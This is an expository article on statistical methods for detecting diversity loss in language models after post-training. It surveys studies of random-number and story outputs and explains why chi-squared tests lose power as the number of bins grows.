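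These reductions compound over a whole answer, because a branching factor of $B$ over $N$ tokens gives an effective number of answers of $B^N$. Over 40 tokens, cutting the branching factor from 10 to about 3.2 reduces that number from $10^{40}$ to $10^{20}$. Sixteen samples from either model would almost certainly all be different. This helps explain why small samples can still look varied after a model has lost most of its possible wordings.

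The branching factor has the opposite weakness to a score based on meaning. One commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* suggested that the model whose stories all ended in wedding parties might still have plenty of entropy at each token, because there are many ways to reach a wedding. An average over tokens could therefore miss that the stories all end the same way.

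### Simulated people and opposing values

A model can give varied answers without representing different points of view. If everyone in a population chooses at random from the same ten colours when asked which colour goes with the word "chalk", their answers will vary even though the people don't differ from one another. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, tried to separate variation between individuals from variation within them. They used ten open models to simulate populations and compared the results with existing human data. In one task, each participant chose one of 88 colours for each word, twice, so that the researchers could compare the two kinds of variation.

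No model matched the human population's diversity on the colour task. Aligned models scored about the same as their unaligned counterparts or lower, except for Google's Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature. In a second task, models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a few unaligned models reached the human level. Murthy and colleagues found that adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than raising the temperature or telling the model to play a particular person, but it still made no model as varied as people.

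In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) asked whether a model that has narrowed can still express other views on request. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They trained three models towards one side and tested them on unseen questions. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all of these questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, which the researchers call default collapse.

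As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most cases, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view; refusals explained little of the decline. Additional training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left the default mostly unchanged. RLHF and DPO also produced both effects. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiment shows what such pressure can do but doesn't estimate the loss in commercial models. It also shows that sampling answers to a neutral prompt can miss this loss, since two models with identical histograms may differ greatly in what a user can get them to say.

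### Why post-training narrows answers

One explanation lies in the penalty that preference tuning places on drifting away from the starting model, or reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits it into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

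Here $\pi$ is the distribution of the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that of the reference model. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high if the model gives answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high if the model spreads its probability widely. The same weight, $\beta$, applies to both terms, and developers usually set it between 0.01 and 0.1.

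Such small weights can turn a 60% majority into odds of 3,300 to 1, because the optimum raises the odds among the judges to the power $1/\beta$. The paper proposes giving the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, which changes the exponent to $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1, the minority's answer would appear 40% of the time. In practice, quality declined as $\alpha$ grew, so the best results came from settings between the usual one and this proportional one.

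GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, also argue that a model that loses diversity has reached the optimum of its objective, so the optimiser is not at fault. The optimum multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, so two answers with the same reward $r$ keep their original odds. If the reference model prefers one of two correct solutions by 99 to 1, the optimum keeps that ratio.

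Under the same formula, a pass-or-fail reward should leave the mix of correct answers unchanged, so something other than the objective must have caused the narrowing among correct answers that Karouzos and colleagues measured. An experiment by Kirk and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with the theory. A larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to the more varied supervised model, but when they increased $\beta$, the variety of answers to the same prompt fell further.

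A second explanation, proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues in 2025, is that annotators tend to prefer familiar, typical text, so the reward is higher for typical answers. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for an answer $y$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the annotators' preference. The optimal policy then raises the reference probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, so even a slight preference can have a large effect when $\beta$ is small. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the distribution over otherwise equally good answers sharpens as it would at a temperature of 0.5, but the sharpening applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

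Neither explanation covers supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward and caused most of the diversity loss in the Think line. The most likely cause there is narrow data, because a model that learns to imitate two other models will reproduce their habits. Schaffelder and Gatt (2026), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that tuning on synthetic text from more varied sources better preserved the breadth of a model's output. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks concentrated probability on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer. First attempts succeeded more often with more training, but the chance of at least one success in several attempts fell rapidly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

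The Olmo 3 results are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because Think and Instruct differ in the style of the examples and in their starting points as well as in the number of sources. A controlled test would be to train copies of one base model on equal amounts of similar data from two, five and twenty sources.

### Evidence against a general loss

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* questioned the focus on RLHF early on. It compared three OpenAI models on a few prompts that asked for a random number. The base model did not consistently have the highest next-token entropy, and on one prompt it had the lowest. The post also argued that the KL penalty should protect against collapse during RLHF, since it keeps the model close to its starting point. The comparison used very few prompts, and a note added later acknowledges that OpenAI's report on GPT-4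 showed lower entropy after RLHF. The narrower claim, that RLHF is not especially responsible for collapse, has better support, since the Think line lost 62% of its diversity before preference tuning began.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity in initial tests of models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected the scores, which were designed for short outputs, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Another possible reason is that the supervised model had learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If those outputs were already narrow, further RLHF had less variety to remove. In the Think line, the embedding distance on general instructions similarly fell from 0.319 to 0.141 at supervised fine-tuning, then stayed almost level, ending at 0.146.

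*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that preference tuning reduces variety of form but preserves variety of content, almost the reverse of what Karouzos and colleagues found. It also reports that preference-tuned models have more "effective" semantic diversity, meaning diversity among outputs good enough to use, than supervised or base models.

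The result for effective diversity is easy to reconcile with a loss of diversity. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which four work, each in a different way. A tuned model also writes 16, of which 14 work, in six different ways. The tuned model produces more distinct working programs, but two of its programs chosen at random are more likely to be alike. Which measure matters depends on whether the user can easily discard the failures. The disagreement about form and content is harder to resolve because the studies used different models, tasks and measures of form.

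### Counting classes of text

A few researchers have sorted free text into classes, which is the first step of a binned test. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared language models' reviews of 742 books with human reviews from Goodreads, using ten human reviews per book and up to ten from each model. One classifier labelled each review as positive or negative, and another assigned it to one of about 2,000 topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the aligned Llama 2 chat model's average sentiment was above 0.85 for most books, while the human averages spread over the whole scale. Raising the temperature and prompting the model to write as a particular person did not remove the gap.

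Wu and colleagues compare models with people, so their results do not isolate the effect of post-training, although they suspect alignment is the root cause. The small samples also cap the topic scores. Ten reviews can cover at most ten topics, so the exponential of the topic entropy can't exceed 10, even if the true distribution is spread evenly over hundreds of topics.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) classifies stories by their emotional arc and how they open. It reports that diversity collapsed in both, even in models trained to preserve it. Classifying the stories this way revealed a loss that had not shown up in the usual scores for wording and embeddings, which developers of such training rely on.

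None of the studies described here reports a test of homogeneity on free text. Their scores summarise how spread out each model's answers are, and two models can have the same spread but different answers. If one model's reviews are half about romance and half about war, and another's are half about comedy and half about travel, their entropy is the same but their histograms do not overlap. The scores also come without a p-value, which matters little for differences as large as those in Olmo 3, averaged over thousands of prompts, but matters more for small differences on a single prompt.

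Wu and colleagues' data would allow a chi-squared test for sentiment, with two bins and a separate table for each book. The same test for topics would spread each book's twenty reviews over about 2,000 bins, leaving nearly all of them empty.

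## Where has the chi-squared test worked on model outputs?

The test works best when a prompt allows only a short list of answers, because a few hundred draws can then fill every bin. Researchers have mostly studied this case by asking models for random numbers. The correct distribution is also known for these requests, since a model that follows the instruction should give every number equally often.

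### An integer from 0 to 10

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 for a random integer between 0 and 10. They compared the base model with four aligned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta aligned one version itself, and the other three used Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. Of those three, one stopped after supervised fine-tuning, one stopped after DPO, and one went through the full recipe, which ends in reinforcement learning. Each model answered until it had given 1,500 valid integers. With 11 bins, the expected count is about 136 per bin, far above any version of the minimum expected count for the test.

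The base models' histograms were fairly flat, with a slight peak at 7. Every aligned version produced 7 much more often, and Meta's version produced it most of the time. West and Potts computed Pearson's statistic for each histogram against a uniform distribution. The statistic was higher for the base models than for a sample from an ordinary random number generator, and it was roughly ten or more times higher for the aligned models than for the base models. Because the statistic depends on the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, a tenfold increase means the typical gap is about three times as large.

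West and Potts use the statistic to measure distance from uniform, not to test the base model against the aligned ones. The two calculations can give very different numbers. If an aligned model answers 7 half the time and divides the rest equally among the other ten integers, its statistic against a uniform distribution is about 3,040 with 1,500 draws. A test of homogeneity against 1,500 draws from a perfectly uniform base model gives about 600. Both are far above 18.3, the 5% critical value for 11 bins. Like any measure of spread, the distance from uniform is the same for a model that favours 3 as for one that favours 7 equally strongly, whereas a test of homogeneity can distinguish them.

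The test of homogeneity would detect a difference this large more than 99% of the time with 100 draws from each model, so it would not need 1,500 draws.

West and Potts also checked whether the aligned models were less uniform only because their probabilities were sharper. They raised the temperature of each 8-billion-parameter aligned model until the entropy of its next token was at least as high as the base model's. The valid answers remained further from uniform than the base model's, and much of the added randomness produced text that was not a valid answer.

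### Lists of ten

In a second experiment, West and Potts asked models for ten random integers at a time and pooled each model's integers into one histogram. The table gives the chi-squared statistic comparing each histogram with a uniform distribution.

| | Base | Meta's version | Tulu, supervised | Tulu, DPO | Tulu, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.9 | 115.1 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
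| 70 billion parameters | 29.2 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

At 70 billion parameters, the fully tuned Tulu model scores 18.3 and the base model 29.2, so the tuned model looks more uniform. But the tuned model's lists most often contain no repeated integer, which happens in only about one in 650 truly random lists of ten integers from 0 to 10. Truly random lists most often contain three repeats, and only the base models matched this.

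Avoiding repeats makes the pooled histogram flatter than chance would. In a list with no repeats, ten of the eleven integers appear once and one is left out, so the variance of an integer's count is $\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{1}{11}$, or about 0.08 per list. In a random list, an integer can appear several times, and the variance is ten times as large. If a model never repeated an integer and left out a random one each time, its chi-squared statistic would average 1, compared with 10 for a random number generator.

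This is the dependence problem that arises whenever one conversation supplies several answers, and it means the values in the table have no valid p-values. The 5% threshold for 11 bins assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to the fully tuned model's 18.3, even though the two happen to be equal.

A model's outputs can be predictable even when their pooled histogram is flat. If a model memorised eleven lists, each leaving out a different integer, and picked one at random, its pooled histogram would be flat, yet anyone who knew the lists could usually guess the rest of one from its first few numbers. The real models were less extreme, but West and Potts found that in every aligned version except the supervised one, the next integer depended heavily on its position in the list.

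To capture all such structure, each complete list would need its own bin. There are $11^{10}$ possible lists, or about 26 billion, so even a million lists would leave nearly all the bins empty. West and Potts instead counted the repeats in each list, which reduces it to a number between 0 and 9. They chose this summary because people who try to produce random sequences are known to avoid repeats. A researcher who did not suspect that habit could have concluded from the pooled counts that the full Tulu recipe had made the larger model more random.

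### Letters, coins and survey answers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for five kinds of random output, with 200 separate calls for each, and rejected uniformity in all five. They used the chi-squared test for three of the five, each of which has a fixed list of answers. They used a binomial test for the coin flip, which came up heads 85% of the time, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions and needs no bins, for decimals between 0 and 1.

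| Request | Favourite answer | Share | Statistic | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 11,971 | 19,800 |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 1,683 | 1,800 |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 1,183 | 5,000 |

The last column shows the statistic for 200 identical answers, which is $n(k-1)$ for $n$ answers and $k$ bins. Ranking predictability by the raw statistics is misleading. The model was more predictable when choosing from 1 to 10 than from 1 to 100, but its statistic was only a seventh as large because there were fewer bins.

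The reported p-values are also inexact, because the chi-squared approximation breaks down far into the tail, even with an expected count of 20 per bin. For the integers from 1 to 10, the approximation gives a p-value below $10^{-300}$, but the probability that 200 fair draws contain any one integer 194 times or more is about $10^{-182}$. The difference doesn't affect anyone's conclusion.

These results show that GPT-4o is far from uniform, but not that post-training made it so, since there was no base version to compare. For that comparison, Jang and colleagues used three open model families and five target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

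$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j |P_j-Q_j|$$

This distance equals the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It averaged about 0.2 for each of the three base models, and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for their tuned versions. Sampling noise explains little of these distances, because a perfect sampler would score about 0.06 with 200 draws over five equally likely options.

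A difference in prompts is harder to rule out. The base models' prompts included three worked examples before each question, because these models do not reliably follow instructions without examples. The tuned models received the question in their usual chat format. West and Potts also used different formats, and sometimes different wording, for base and aligned models.

Jang and colleagues controlled for differences in prompting by keeping one prompt and changing only the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's and added varying amounts of the difference to the base model. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the average distance from the targets was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 125% of it. For OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, adding the whole change from supervised fine-tuning raised the distance from 0.24 to 0.32. Differences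 in prompting therefore can't explain the whole gap between base and tuned models.

Jang and colleagues also used the chi-squared test to compare two sets of model answers, as one would to compare a base model with an aligned model. They had GPT-4o answer survey questions as 100 different people, and tested whether simulated Democrats and Republicans gave different answers. The test detected a difference on 27 of 50 questions. On six questions, all the simulated people gave the same answer, so there was nothing to test. When the researchers varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from call to call, the test detected a difference on 33 questions, and only two questions still had a single answer. With a handful of options and 100 answers, the test could detect differences between groups, including some that the model's lack of variety had hidden.

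### Computing the probabilities instead

A researcher who can read a model's token probabilities doesn't need to sample if the list of answers is short. Ansari used a program to compute the probability of each integer from 1 to $N$ as a complete answer. For 17, the program multiplies together the probabilities of the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model stops there. Without the stop probability, the figure for 1 would include answers such as 17 that begin with the same digit. Most models treat a number with a leading space as a different token, so the program scores both versions and adds the results. With $N=100$, this takes at most 200 short computations, about as much work as the usual sampling experiment.

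The sum of these probabilities is the chance that the model gives a valid answer. Dividing each probability by the sum gives the distribution among valid answers, which a researcher would otherwise estimate by discarding the invalid ones.

Discarding invalid answers can mislead. Mistral 7B's base model had a distance from uniform of only 0.061 for integers from 1 to 30, which would have made it the most uniform model in the study, but Ansari excluded it because only 2.7% of its answers were valid. West and Potts report that they discarded only a small fraction of each model's answers, so this problem should not affect their histograms much.

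Fifteen pairs of base and tuned models gave enough valid answers to compare. For integers from 1 to 30, the tuned model's answers were less uniform than the base model's in all 15 pairs. Google's Gemma 3 4B changed the most, with its total variation distance from uniform rising from 0.135 to 0.966. The maximum for 30 integers is 0.967, which a model reaches by always giving the same answer. Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B changed the least, from 0.145 to 0.260.

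A significance test would add nothing to the comparison within a pair, because no sampling is involved and there is no chance variation to rule out. Any difference in the computed probabilities is a real difference between the distributions, though one still has to judge how large and how general it is.

Exact computation still leaves some numerical error. Ansari ran many of the models on two machines with different hardware and number formats. At temperature 1, the two versions of a distribution typically differed by about 0.02, and in one comparison in ten they differed by more than 0.05. A change of 0.01 after tuning could therefore be a rounding effect, but the smallest change among the 15 pairs was 0.115.

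Computing the probabilities also separates the effect of the model from that of the sampling routine, while a histogram of sampled answers reflects both. Ansari applied a common sampling rule that keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. At temperature 1, the rule added a median of 0.035 to the distance from uniform, much less than tuning did.

Generalising to other models means treating each pair as a single observation. If tuning were equally likely to move a model in either direction, the probability that all 15 pairs would move the same way is about 0.00006. Ansari cautions that this figure overstates the evidence, because related models are not independent and eight of the 15 pairs are Qwen models. No model had more than 8 billion parameters, and the base and tuned models again received different prompts.

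Exact distances also let us work out how well a chi-squared test would have done. By the triangle inequality, the SmolLM2 models are at least $0.260-0.145=0.115$ apart. If two distributions are a distance $\delta$ apart and each model gives $n$ answers, the difference raises the average statistic by roughly $2n\delta^2$ or more. With 30 bins and $\delta=0.115$, 80% power takes at most about 920 answers from each model, or about 31 per bin, so the chi-squared distribution would be reliable too. For the median pair, whose distance from uniform rose by 0.482, about 50 answers from each model would be enough, though a researcher with so few should get the p-value by shuffling the labels.

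Enumeration requires a short list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities. Developers of closed models usually reveal few or none of these probabilities. Even with an open model, scoring all 26 billion lists of ten integers would take far too much compute.

### One answer per bin

Even a list of 100 possible answers can be too long for a typical sample. Coronado-Blázquez, whose earlier study Ansari summarises, collected 75,600 random numbers from language models, but spread them over six models, seven languages, six temperatures and three ranges. This left 100 answers for each combination, so when the range was 1 to 100, the expected count was one per bin.

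In a sample of 100 draws, a uniform source would miss about 37 of the 100 integers and would usually give at least one of them four or more times. Its total variation distance from uniform, measured from the sample, would average 0.37, although the true distance is zero. Ansari's exact distance for the median base model over this range is 0.24, which is smaller than the 0.37 expected from sampling error alone.

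A sample this small can still expose a severe collapse. The median tuned model's exact distance over this range is 0.84, and no uniform source would produce anything similar in 100 draws. Jang and colleagues had two expected answers per bin when they asked for integers from 1 to 100, but the sparse counts did not matter because the number 42 made up 78% of the answers. The sparse counts also did not matter for the least concentrated model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. It produced 59 different integers in 200 calls, where a uniform source would produce about 87. Those figures alone put the chi-squared statistic above 300, while a uniform source would average about 99 and rarely exceed 130.

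The test can easily miss smaller changes. With 100 answers from each SmolLM2 model instead of 920, and still only 30 bins, its power could be as low as 10%.

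## Why does the test lose power as dimensions are added?

A random integer has only one feature that matters, but a story has many, such as theme, mood, setting and narrator, and post-training might narrow any of them. A researcher who doesn't know which ones narrowed could record several features and give each combination of values its own bin. Each feature is then a dimension, and the bins are cells in a grid. Embeddings work the same way if the researcher divides the range of each coordinate into intervals.

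A grid with $b$ intervals on each of $d$ axes has $b^d$ cells. With five intervals per axis, two axes give 25 cells, five give 3,125 and ten give 9,765,625. If two models each supply 200 outputs, the two-axis grid averages 16 outputs per cell, while at least 9,765,225 cells of the ten-axis grid are empty.

Splitting cells more finely makes a difference between the models harder to tell apart from chance, even though it doesn't shrink the difference. Regol and Coates (2024) point out in *Categorical Generative Model Evaluation via Synthetic Distribution Coarsening* that merging cells can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions, so splitting them can never reduce it.

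### A fixed signal in growing noise

Let $M_j$ and $N_j$ be the numbers of outputs in cell $j$ from the base model and the aligned model. With $n$ outputs from each model, Pearson's statistic simplifies to

$$X^2=\sum_j \frac{(M_j-N_j)^2}{M_j+N_j}$$

where the sum runs over the occupied cells. If the models have the same distribution over $k$ well-filled cells, the statistic averages about $k-1$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2(k-1)}$. If the cell probabilities are $p_j$ for the base model and $q_j$ for the aligned model, the difference raises the average by about

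$$n\sum_j \frac{(p_j-q_j)^2}{p_j+q_j}$$

Power depends on how large this increase, the signal, is compared with the standard deviation, the noise.

Suppose the base model's outputs are spread evenly over all $k$ cells, and the aligned model's are spread evenly over half of them. A cell that the aligned model no longer uses has $p_j=1/k$ and $q_j=0$, and adds $1/k$ to the sum. A cell that it still uses has $q_j=2/k$, and adds $1/(3k)$. With $k/2$ cells of each kind, the sum is $\frac12+\frac16=\frac23$. The signal is therefore $2n/3$, which does not depend on $k$.

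| Axes | Cells | Signal ($n=200$) | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 133 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 133 | 79 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 133 | 4,419 | 0.03 |

With many cells, the statistic must be about 1.6 standard deviations above its average to be significant at the 5% level. On these figures, the test is almost certain to detect the collapse on two axes and detects it about half the time on five. On ten axes, it detects the collapse barely more often than its false-positive rate. A more drastic collapse would not be much easier to detect, because the signal cannot exceed $2n$, its value when the two models have no cells in common. On ten axes that is 400, less than a tenth of the noise.

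These formulas assume well-filled cells, so they are only a guide when counts are sparse. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Valiant and colleagues, 2013) derives the correction. If a cell holds $\lambda$ outputs on average from the two models together, its share of the signal is multiplied by $1-(1-e^{-\lambda})/\lambda$. This factor is 0.94 when $\lambda$ is 16, and roughly $\lambda/2$ when $\lambda$ is small. On five axes, where $\lambda$ averages 0.13, the signal drops from 133 to about 6. If the researcher gets the p-value by shuffling labels, the noise also drops, from 79 to about 5, because most occupied cells hold a single output and contribute the same amount under every shuffle. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 1.1 instead of 1.7, and the power is less than a third.

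### When every output is different

On ten axes, the 400 outputs will almost always land in 400 different cells. A cell with one output has an expected count of ½ for each model and observed counts of 1 and 0, so it adds ½ + ½ = 1 to the statistic, whichever model produced the output. With 400 such cells, the statistic is exactly 400. In general, when every output has its own cell, Pearson's statistic equals the total number of outputs for any arrangement of the labels, even if the samples differ in size.

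Every shuffle of the labels gives 400 again, so the permutation test returns a p-value of 1. The chi-squared distribution with 399 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of occupied cells, gives a p-value of about 0.48. Neither p-value carries any information about the models. Both would be the same if the base model wrote 200 different sea stories and the aligned model wrote 200 different westerns, because the statistic ignores which cells are close together.

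Only cells that hold at least two outputs can provide evidence of a difference between the models. A cell with two outputs adds 2 to the statistic if they match, meaning both came from the same model, and 0 otherwise. Shuffling the model labels makes these cases almost equally likely, so each such cell works like a fair coin flip. If no cell holds more than two outputs, the test only measures whether unusually many pairs match. Four pairs can't give a significant result at the 5% level, because the p-value is about 1/16 even if all four match. With five matching pairs, it is about 1/32. The effective sample size is therefore the number of pairs, which is nearly always zero for 400 outputs on ten axes.

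### Counting collisions

A collision is a pair of outputs that fall in the same cell. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, study a version of the chi-squared statistic without the denominators, and show that it depends on collisions alone. Let $C_{BB}$ be the number of collisions between two base outputs, $C_{AA}$ the number between two aligned outputs, and $C_{BA}$ the number between one of each. Then

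$$\sum_j (M_j-N_j)^2 = 2n + 2\,(C_{BB}+C_{AA}-C_{BA})$$

The term $2n$ is the same however the outputs are distributed among the bins, so all the evidence comes from the number of collisions within the samples minus the number between them. There are about $n^2$ within-sample pairs and $n^2$ between-sample pairs, so the two collision counts are nearly equal on average if the models have the same distribution.

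Collisions are rare when there are many possible outputs. Suppose the base model has a million equally likely outputs. A sample of 200 contains 19,900 pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so we should expect 0.02 collisions. If the aligned model uses only a tenth of the outputs, the expected number rises to 0.2. In most experiments neither sample will contain a collision, so the tenfold collapse won't show up in the data.

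With 1,400 draws from each model, we should expect about 1 collision among the base outputs, 10 among the aligned outputs and 2 between the two samples. Pearson's test with shuffled labels would detect the difference about three-quarters of the time. Seven times as many draws give about 50 times as many collisions, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

With $k$ equally likely outputs, the expected number of collisions in a sample reaches 1 at about $\sqrt{2k}$ draws, which is still far too many for whole texts. In the earlier example, the model with a reduced branching factor had the equivalent of $10^{20}$ equally likely answers of 40 tokens, so it would take about 14 billion draws. Real outputs are not equally likely, so a model that favours some of them will repeat itself sooner. *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete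 data* (Paninski) uses the fact that collisions are least likely when every outcome has the same probability.

The same threshold appears in older work on sparse counts, which looked for conditions under which Pearson's statistic is approximately normal when there are many cells. In the 1950s Tumanyan required the expected count in every cell to grow without limit. Steck, Holst and Morris later allowed small counts, provided that they did not shrink towards zero. Rempała and Wesołowski (2016), in *Double asymptotics for the chi-square statistic*, relaxed the condition further for the goodness-of-fit test. For equally likely cells, they found three cases:

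- If $n/\sqrt{k}$ grows without limit, the statistic is approximately normal.
- If $n/\sqrt{k}$ approaches a constant $c$, the statistic follows a shifted and rescaled Poisson distribution. The Poisson variable has mean $c^2/2$, which is the expected number of collisions.
- If $n/\sqrt{k}$ shrinks to zero, the variation in the standardised statistic disappears, because there are no collisions left to count.

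Cells with very unequal probabilities can also cause false positives. Van Wingerde drew samples from a normal distribution, sorted them into more and more intervals of equal width, and tested them against the same distribution. With too many intervals for the sample size, the p-values clustered near zero. Van Wingerde's proof guarantees the chi-squared approximation only if the number of cells grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, which is about 33 for 10,000 outputs. This limit is much stricter than necessary for equally likely cells.

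Balakrishnan and Wasserman argue that the search for normal limits was partly misdirected, because a test can have high power even if its statistic is far from normal. Setting the threshold by simulation or shuffling removes the false positives, but no threshold helps when no two outputs fall in the same bin.

### When a few cells are common and most are rare

Text categories often include a few common ones and many rare ones. This weakens Pearson's test even when the researcher uses only one axis, because dividing by the expected count gives a rare cell as much influence on the statistic as a common one. According to *USP* (2021), which proposes a replacement for Pearson's test of independence, the denominators weight the test towards differences in low-probability cells, where the counts are usually too small to trust.

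Suppose a researcher sorts 200 outputs from each model into 2,000 classes whose probabilities under the base model are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The most common class has a probability of 12% in the base model and 22% in the aligned model, where the other classes shrink in proportion. A test on that class alone would detect the change about 75% of the time, while Pearson's test on all 2,000 classes, calibrated by shuffling the model labels, would detect it only 20% to 25% of the time. The change in the most common class raises the statistic by about 6, but the other classes add random variation with a standard deviation of nearly 8.

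Plunkett and Park (2017), in *Two-Sample Test for Sparse High Dimensional Multinomial Distributions*, leave out the denominators and subtract what chance alone would add. With equal samples, their statistic is

$$D=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j\left[(M_j-N_j)^2-M_j-N_j\right]$$

By the collision identity, this equals $2(C_{BB}+C_{AA}-C_{BA})/n^2$. It estimates $\sum_j(p_j-q_j)^2$ without bias, so common classes get more weight. If the researcher set the threshold by shuffling, it would detect the change in the 2,000-class example about 70% of the time, almost as often as the test that uses only the right class.

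Plunkett and Park also derive the power of their test when no single cell dominates. It depends on the ratio

$$\frac{n\sum_j(p_j-q_j)^2}{\sqrt{2\sum_j(p_j+q_j)^2}}$$

For the collapse onto half of $k$ equally likely cells, this ratio is $n/\sqrt{10k}$. Reaching 80% power requires a ratio of about 2.5, which takes about $8\sqrt{k}$ outputs from each model, or roughly 440 for 3,125 cells and 25,000 for the ten-axis grid. Each additional axis with five intervals multiplies the required number of outputs by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. Removing the denominators therefore does little to help detect a collapse that affects equally likely cells.

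Chan and colleagues make a smaller correction, similar to one that Zelterman proposed in 1987. They subtract $M_j+N_j$ from each numerator but keep the denominator. With samples of equal size, this lowers Pearson's statistic by 1 for each occupied cell. Shuffling the labels does not change which cells are occupied, so the permutation test gives the same p-value with or without the correction. The correction matters only if a researcher sets the threshold another way.

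Simulations confirm that the best statistic depends on which probabilities change. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials*, compared goodness-of-fit tests on 200 draws from 2,000 categories. When the null distribution was uniform, Pearson's test did about as well as the alternatives. When the null probabilities were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and only the two largest changed, Pearson's test could fail dramatically. They propose a truncated statistic, which replaces any probability below $1/k$ in the denominators with $1/k$. This limits noise from rare categories, but other tests did better when the change was spread over all categories.

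Balakrishnan and Wasserman's review finds the opposite weakness in the plain sum of squared differences, which did well when the change affected a few common categories and poorly when it was spread out. *USP* reports a gain over Pearson's test in a sparse example and no loss in an example where all the probabilities were nearly equal. A statistic that emphasises common categories is suited to detecting a model that starts to repeat one theme, but it could miss a model that has lost many rare themes.

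Unequal sample sizes can also reduce the test's power. In the review's two-sample simulations with 400 categories, the power of a corrected chi-squared test sometimes fell when one sample grew from 200 to 2,000 and the other stayed at 200. Generating more outputs from only the base model may therefore not help this test. A statistic based on absolute differences made better use of the larger sample.

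### How well could any test do?

A better statistic might conceivably avoid the problem entirely. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how many draws the best possible test needs to detect every difference above a given size. They usually measure this size by $\varepsilon=\sum_j|p_j-q_j|$, twice the total variation distance.

If one distribution is known and uniform, Paninski proved that a number of draws of the order of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ is both sufficient and necessary. The test counts the cells that hold exactly one draw, since uneven distributions produce more collisions and therefore fewer such cells. If both distributions are unknown, as when a researcher can only sample from the two models, Chan and colleagues proved that the requirement is of the order of

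$$\max\left\{\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{k^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right\}$$

For a given $n$ and $k$, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is of order $k^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$ with one sample, and the larger of $k^{1/2}/n^{3/4}$ and $k^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$ with two. The table gives the required sample sizes for $\varepsilon=1$, the size of a collapse onto half the cells. It omits constant factors, so it shows how the requirements grow but not how many outputs to collect.

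| Cells | One distribution known | Both unknown | Estimating every probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| 3,125 | 56 | 214 | 3,125 |
| 9,765,625 | 3,125 | 45,700 | 9,765,625 |

Detecting a difference therefore takes far fewer draws than estimating the distributions, and a test can work even when most cells are empty. The number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of axes, because $\sqrt{k}$ is $b^{d/2}$ and $k^{2/3}$ is $b^{2d/3}$.

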